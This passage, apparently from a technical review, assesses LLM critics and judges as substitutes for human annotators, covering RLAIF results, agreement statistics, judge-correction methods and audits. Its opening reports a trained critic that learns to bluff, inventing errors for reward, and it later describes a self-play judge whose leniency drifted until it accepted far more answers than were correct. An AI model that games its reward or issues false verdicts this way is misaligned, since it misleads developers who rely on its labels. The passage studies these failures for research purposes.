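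| Critique | at most 50 to 150 words | at most 768 tokens |

Kenton and colleagues put most weight on the choice of problems. The Qwen policy could already solve most of them, which they believe led Wells and colleagues to weaken it by restricting its reasoning. When most solutions are right, a critic has few real errors to find, and if its reasoning is also restricted, it will miss some of those. Bluffing is then its best source of reward. On harder problems, searching for real errors earns reward more often.

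The limits on text probably contributed as well. Kenton and colleagues gave their critic plenty of room to look for a fault but only 150 words to argue about it. Wells and colleagues' critic had the same 768-token allowance for both, which is enough for a critique several times longer than 150 words. The critic spoke last in both experiments, except when Kenton and colleagues added a reply, so the order of speaking is a less likely explanation for the difference. None of these explanations is certain, because the experiments differ in many ways at once and Wells and colleagues' main results come from a single run of each design.

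A solver can improve while its judge gets worse, probably because only the comparison between solutions matters, as in GRPO. Suppose that harsh critiques cut the judge's acceptance of right solutions from 80% to 30%, and of wrong ones from 20% to 5%. A right solution then gets an average reward of 0.30 and a wrong one 0.05, so training still favours right solutions even though the judge rejects most of them. A developer who wants only a better solver could tolerate this for as long as the gap lasts. But the system has already failed anyone who wants to use the verdicts as labels or to learn from the critiques what is wrong with a solution.

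## Can critiques replace human annotators outside mathematics?

DeepSeek's models could take over the labelling of proofs because a proof is either valid or not, and another model can check a reported gap. A summary, a short story or a piece of business advice has no such fact behind it, only what competent people would accept. Human annotation of this kind of work covers four jobs, and a model may be able to do some of them and not others:

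- deciding what counts as good, such as whether a summary of a patient's notes may leave out a normal test result
- supplying the labels for training, often tens of thousands of them
- measuring how often the judge is wrong, and in which direction
- auditing the finished model before people rely on it

### Training labels

The evidence for replacement is strongest for training labels. Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, trained the same small policy once on human preference labels and once on labels from a larger model, PaLM 2 L. People then compared the results with each other and with the policy before reinforcement learning:

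| Comparison | Summaries | Helpful dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| AI feedback preferred to starting policy | 71% | 63% |
| Human feedback preferred to starting policy | 73% | 64% |
| AI feedback preferred to human feedback | 50% | 52% |

The two kinds of feedback produced statistically indistinguishable results on both tasks. On a third task, avoiding harmful replies, AI feedback did better. People rated 88% of responses harmless from the policy trained with AI feedback, compared with 76% for the one trained with human feedback and 64% for the starting policy. Lee and colleagues estimated that the model's labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

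The labels didn't have to be very accurate, because scattered mistakes largely cancel out over thousands of pairs. A labeller the same size as the policy agreed with people on only 62.7% of summary pairs, but the policy trained on its labels still beat the starting policy 68% of the time.

Written reasons contributed little to this success. With a short prompt and no examples, asking the labeller to explain its reasoning before choosing raised its agreement with people by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points. With detailed instructions, the effect ranged from a gain of 1.2 points to a loss of 2.4, depending on the task and the number of examples in the prompt. A scalar reward model then learned from the preferences alone, so the explanations never reached the policy. The experiment supports replacing annotators with a model, whether or not that model writes critiques.

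Lee and colleagues' best model labeller agreed with people on 78% of summary pairs, compared with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement between people. This comparison favours the model, because the researchers had kept only pairs on which the human annotator was highly confident. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with people more than 80% of the time, but agreement was about 70% when the two chatbots were of similar quality and nearly 100% when one was far better. GRPO compares several answers from a single policy, which tend to be close in quality, so the 70% figure is the better guide to training.

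Critiques can also supplement human labels, so that fewer are needed. Ye and colleagues added GPT-4 Turbo's critiques to 5,000 labelled pairs, and the resulting reward model was more accurate than one trained on 200,000 pairs without critiques. This result is the source of the estimate that a good critique is worth 40 preference pairs. With critiques from a weaker model, Command R+, the 5,000 pairs were equivalent to about 90,000 without critiques, a factor of 18.

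These factors depend heavily on how badly the model did with so little data. Trained on 5,000 pairs without critiques, it chose the right response in only 25% of ordinary chat comparisons, which is worse than guessing. With 10,000 pairs, its chat accuracy rose to 91%. At 200,000 pairs, Command R+'s critiques made almost no difference. Critiques can therefore save a developer a lot of annotation if it has few labels, but not if it has plenty.

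### Whose standard?

Someone has to decide what the labels should reward, and in creative writing, models' default standards often differ from readers'. In *Beyond Correctness* (2025), general-purpose judges picked the text that people preferred in only 53.9% of pairs on average. OpenAI's o3 agreed with people on 72.0% of the poem pairs but only 21.7% of the script pairs. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so o3 could evidently tell the scripts in a pair apart but tended to favour the one that annotators liked less.

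Judges that reasoned explicitly did no better on that benchmark than those that didn't, and in *LitBench* (2025), written reasoning lowered the accuracy of generative reward models on stories to 72%. Training on preferences helped. The 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 chose correctly in 81.8% of the English pairs in *Beyond Correctness*. A reward model that *LitBench* trained on Reddit users' choices also worked on newly generated stories, where readers preferred the story it ranked higher 57% of the time and the other story 41%. The best prompted judge did no better than chance on those stories.

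A suitable judge can still be a good source of reward for creative writing. In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models* (2025), a judge that returned only 0 or 1 generally trained better policies than a conventional reward model did, and the procedure was simpler. But some judges prefer a model's writing to an expert's, and training against them would move the policy further from expert writing. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6, were asked to write a section of a research paper and to judge the result against the published section. They preferred the model's version in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on which model wrote and which judged.

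The researchers then adjusted the judge's rubrics until they favoured expert writing on a set of training papers, and the preference also reversed on papers held back for testing. This required no new annotation, because published papers already record what experts consider acceptable. The method assumes that the expert's version is better, which will not be true of every section of every paper. Adjusting the rubrics this way can also make them reward the habits of expert prose as well as its merits.

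Experts and ordinary readers may also want different things. In *Death of the Novel(ty)* (2025), a model's scores for the novelty of a passage predicted the preferences of both groups, but its scores for how well the wording worked in context matched only those of ordinary readers. Whether a judge "agrees with people" therefore depends partly on which people the developer chooses for the comparison.

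Developers often correct judges for favouring length, but human annotators sometimes rate longer text higher too. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that summary length correlated with human quality scores at 0.79 on one dataset, and correcting for length there made the judge worse at finding the best summaries. The same correction helped on another dataset, where length was misleading. The judge's verdicts look the same in both cases, so a developer can tell which case applies only by using human scores.

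Models can, however, draft a standard for people to approve. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), expert graders wrote their own rubrics for business questions before reviewing model-written ones, so they were well placed to notice anything missing. They found the model's rubric acceptable or mainly acceptable every time. Applying the rubric was less successful. The judge's scores averaged 6.4 points higher than the human scores, and only 40% fell within 10 points of them.

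### Why high agreement can hide a systematic error

Two judges can agree with people equally often and still give a model very different scores. Suppose people rate 70 of a model's 100 answers as good, and each judge agrees with them on 85 of the 100. If one judge accepts all the good answers and 15 of the bad ones, it gives the model a score of 85%. If the other rejects all the bad answers and 15 of the good ones, it gives the model 55%.

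Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove the general version in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*. A judge that agrees with people at a rate $r$ can overrate or underrate a model by as much as $1-r$. If it overrates one model and underrates another, it can reverse any difference smaller than $2(1-r)$. At 85% agreement, this limit is 30 points, far more than usually separates leading models. To guarantee the order of two models that differ by two points, a judge would need agreement above 99%.

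The danger is greatest when the models are better than the judge. Suppose a judge answers 84% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly and grades models against its own answers. One model gets all of those questions right plus another 6%, for a true score of 90%. A second gets the same 84% right plus another 12%, for a true score of 96%. The judge marks the extra correct answers wrong and the models' remaining errors right, because those errors match its own, so the first model scores 94% and the second 88%.

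Agreement can be high even when the judge's verdicts are random. If 90% of a model's answers are good, a judge that accepts 90% of answers at random will agree with people 82% of the time, and its average score will be exactly right.

Disagreement among annotators adds to the difficulty, because a judge can hardly agree with people more reliably than they agree with each other. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), five trained annotators labelled items for six tasks. At least four of them chose the same label for 89.9% of items on the easiest task but only 44.8% on the hardest, even though its guidelines were by far the longest. When a judge disagrees with one annotator on such a task, it is hard to tell which of them is wrong.

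A model judge can agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still not be as good as a person. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) provides an example. The study sorted what models did with a claim after a user had disputed it into four categories, and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for agreement by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an expert and 0.54 between two experts, which the study takes as a sign that the categories are hard for everyone. But when both experts had chosen the same category, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time. It should have done well on those cases if unclear cases were the whole problem, so it evidently separated the categories differently than the experts did. Merging the four categories into two raised the figure to 85.2%.

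In medicine, agreement between model judges and humans varies with how narrow the question is. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), a judge and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95.4% of 3,864 specific rubric items, though all the items concerned answers from one model. *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.649 between a judge and medical experts on whether whole answers to exam questions were correct. The experts focused on clinically important errors, while the judge relied more on overlap in wording with the reference answer and often missed errors of context. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a comparison of five judges with clinicians in which even the best judge reproduced the human ratings on only some of eleven criteria, and combining the judges helped little. It recommends testing a judge against physicians on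 each criterion separately, because accuracy in judging completeness does not carry over to safety.

### Correcting a judge with a few human labels

A developer who knows how a judge errs can correct its average score without relabelling everything. Suppose that a judge accepts 80% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of these and accept 74%, while the judge accepts 82% of the same 200. The judge is clearly too lenient. It also found the 200 slightly better than the full set, which suggests that the people happened to see a good sample. A method called prediction-powered inference uses both facts:

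$$\hat{\theta} = \bar{h} + \lambda\,(\bar{J}_{\text{all}} - \bar{J}_{\text{sample}})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average human label, and the two $\bar{J}$ terms are the judge's averages on all the answers and on the labelled sample. The weight λ reflects how informative the judge is. With λ at 0.8, the estimate is 74 + 0.8 × (80 − 82), or 72.4%. The judge's leniency cancels out because it raises both averages equally.

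The remaining uncertainty depends on the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the human labels. With the best λ and unlimited model labels, the variance is

$$\text{Var}(\hat{\theta}) = (1-\rho^2)\,\frac{\text{Var}(h)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of human labels and $\text{Var}(h)/n$ is the variance from using those labels alone. A correlation of 0.7 cuts the variance to 51%, so 200 human labels do the work of 392, and the saving is about half. A correlation of 0.5 saves only a quarter of the labels, and one of 0.9 saves about four fifths. Once the model labels are plentiful, adding more of them achieves nothing.

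### A limit for the strongest models

Dorner and colleagues prove that no unbiased method can do better than this when the verdicts are yes or no, people label a random sample, and the method uses only the labels, not the questions. They then consider the case where the evaluated model is at least as good as its judge. Specifically, they assume that the model's share of good answers is at least as high as the judge's agreement with the true labels, and that this agreement is at least 50%. Under these assumptions, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so a judge can at most double the value of each human label.

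The reason is that the judge makes at least as many mistakes as there are failures to find. Suppose 90 of 100 answers are good and the judge makes ten mistakes. In the most favourable case, it rejects all ten bad answers and ten good ones, so half of its rejections are wrong. Then ρ² is 0.44 and each human label is worth 1.8. If the judge instead makes its ten mistakes by accepting the ten bad answers, it accepts every answer and is worthless.

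Real judges did no better. On a test of general knowledge and on Zheng and colleagues' chat questions, the gain from yes-or-no verdicts was below a factor of two, and often well below that, except when strong judges assessed a much weaker model. Using the judge's probabilities instead helped somewhat, but did not change the conclusion for strong models.

There are several ways around the theorem's limit, most of which Dorner and colleagues point out. Judging may be much easier than doing the task, or a developer may have enough data to train a specialised judge. If the judge makes only half as many mistakes as the model, the limit rises from two to four. Choosing samples selectively rather than at random can also help, although it seldom helped much in their tests.

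Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, drop the requirement that the method be unbiased. They estimate the judge's true-positive and false-positive rates together with the model's failure rate, and restrict the two judge rates to values that are plausible given the human labels. This can introduce a small bias, but it prevents large swings in the estimate when there are few human labels. A version that treats confident and unconfident verdicts separately reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. If the error is inversely proportional to the number of labels, a 30% reduction is equivalent to having about 40% more labels, which is useful but does not change the scale of the labeling work.

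The theorem is about measuring an average accurately, so it doesn't limit how many training labels a model can supply. Training needs labels that rank the better response first often enough. The theorem also doesn't favour every human annotator, because, as Dorner and colleagues note, it applies equally to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the model they evaluate.

### Corrections that go out of date

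An older correction uses the judge's error rates directly. If a judge accepts a share $p$ of all answers, the share that is really good is

$$a = \frac{p-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}$$

This is the acceptance formula from Zhou's self-play experiment, solved for $a$. It still works when the share of good answers changes, as long as the judge's two error rates stay the same. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* shows that this approach and prediction-powered inference belong to the same family of methods.

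A judge's error rates do not stay constant during training. After two rounds of self-play, Zhou's judge accepted 93.8% of answers. Its original error rates would have implied that (0.938 − 0.651)/(0.964 − 0.651), or 92%, of the answers were correct, but only 20.2% were. People who labelled even 50 of the new answers would have seen the problem, but no number of labels from before training could have revealed it.

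Correcting an average also does not fix the individual rewards that GRPO uses. In *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) adjust those rewards using a small set of about 2,000 labelled judgements. Their judge assesses each criterion under six differently worded prompts. They treat a verdict that changes with the wording as uncertain, and use a comparison with the labelled judgements to determine how much weight it should get.

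In their example, an anxious user asks for help with a job interview. One response is warm and practical, and the other is correct but curt. The judge wrongly credits the curt response with an empathetic tone, so it wins by four criteria to three. Giving less weight to the uncertain verdict on tone can put the warm response, which people preferred, ahead. Pan and colleagues report better accuracy and better policies with this method. The method cannot help when the judge makes the same mistake under all six wordings, because the wrong verdict then appears certain.

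### Auditing the finished model

An audit has to establish whether a model is good enough, which is harder than ranking it against others. For *EuroExec* (Arnal, Denfir and colleagues, 2026), 47 business experts wrote 413 tasks from their own experience, each with a checklist of what a good answer must contain. Two experts graded every answer from six models, which took more than 4,000 hours. DeepSeek-V4-Pro then graded the same answers.

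| Model | Rubric score out of 5, experts | Rubric score out of 5, judge | Checklist met, experts | Checklist met, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 4.14 | 4.54 | 61.9% | 61.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.91 | 4.11 | 58.4% | 51.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 3.78 | 3.86 | 51.5% | 47.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.64 | 3.45 | 47.5% | 39.9% |
| GLM-5.2 | 3.41 | 3.22 | 42.9% | 34.5% |
| Mistral Large | 3.04 | 2.72 | 37.8% | 27.2% |

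The judge ranked the six models in the same order as the experts on both measures. On individual tasks, its rankings of the answers also correlated better with an expert's (0.47 to 0.51) than two experts' rankings did with each other (0.34 to 0.43). A developer who only wanted to know which model was best could have used the judge and saved the 4,000 hours.

The judge's score levels did not match the experts'. On the rubric, the judge overrated the best models and underrated the worst. On the checklist, it scored every model lower than the experts did, by 0.9 points for Fable 5 and 10.6 for Mistral Large. A company deciding whether an answer meets a professional standard would get a different result from the judge than from the experts, and the size of the error would depend on the model.

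Arnal and colleagues argue that the judge's correlations are high only because its scores are more widely spread. That cannot be the full explanation, because they use Kendall's τ, which depends only on the order of the answers, not on the distances between their scores. The judge probably favoured the generally stronger model consistently across tasks, while the experts sometimes preferred a weaker model's answer to a particular question. Ranking answers by the overall quality of the model that wrote them would correlate fairly well with most experts, even without understanding the task.

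When failures are rare, an audit needs to check the judge's passes as well as the failures it reports. In *ShellBench* (2026), which tests AI agents on everyday computer tasks, a judge agreed with annotators on 89.9% of 278 sampled verdicts. The rate was about the same on safety criteria, but annotators overturned 7 of the judge's 17 failing verdicts and 3 of its 84 passing ones. The false alarms waste some time, but the wrong passes are more serious. At that rate, 10,000 passes would include about 360 violations, and people who reviewed only the failures would never find them.

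Models can still help people decide where to spend their annotation time. According to *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), experts agreed with each other 93% of the time on texts that several models had classified the same way, and 60% of the time on texts where the models disagreed. Disagreement between models can therefore be used to find the difficult cases with little effort. People also have to label some of the cases that look easy, because models that agree can all be wrong, as ProofVerifier's audit showed. The labels used for checking must come from people, whereas those in Wahi's test of a code judge came mostly from another model.

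Sometimes the simplest way to reduce human annotation is to run a smaller study. Arnal and colleagues found that about 100 tasks, a quarter of the number they used, would have been enough to rank their six models.

### What people's reasons add

There are arguments for replacing annotators besides cost. *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) notes that disagreement between annotators makes human evaluation hard to reproduce, which matters when a developer has to evaluate a model continuously during training. Models also notice things that people miss. When annotators disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed them its judgement. The annotators called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something, though others may have been persuaded by a fluent argument. As models come to outperform the available annotators, agreement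 with those annotators also becomes a poorer measure of a judge's quality.

The opposing view is that human annotators remain necessary because only they can supply the reasons for their preferences. Suppose that a doctor prefers the longer of two summaries of a patient's notes. A model can write one critique that praises the summary's thoroughness and another that praises its mention of a drug allergy. Both critiques fit the label, but they lead to very different policies, one that includes everything and one that looks for whatever could harm the patient. The label doesn't show which reason the doctor had, but we can find out by asking the doctor.

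For the same reason, *Thomson* (2026) draws the criteria for judges in specialised professional fields from expert annotations, then tests the judges against such annotations. It warns that inconsistent annotations undermine both steps, and recommends closing gaps in the written guidelines before experts start labelling. Much of the experts' work then goes into stating the standard rather than applying it thousands of times.

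This view does not require people to explain every label. EnGRICH needed human critiques for only a fifth of its pairs, and a rubric fitted to published papers needed no new critiques. But people do have to write new explanations as the model changes, because a judge built on experts' explanations of earlier faults in the model's advice may not recognise faults the model learns later. Lee and colleagues, whose results are still among the best evidence for AI labels, wrote that trained human experts should remain the gold standard in medicine, law and employment.
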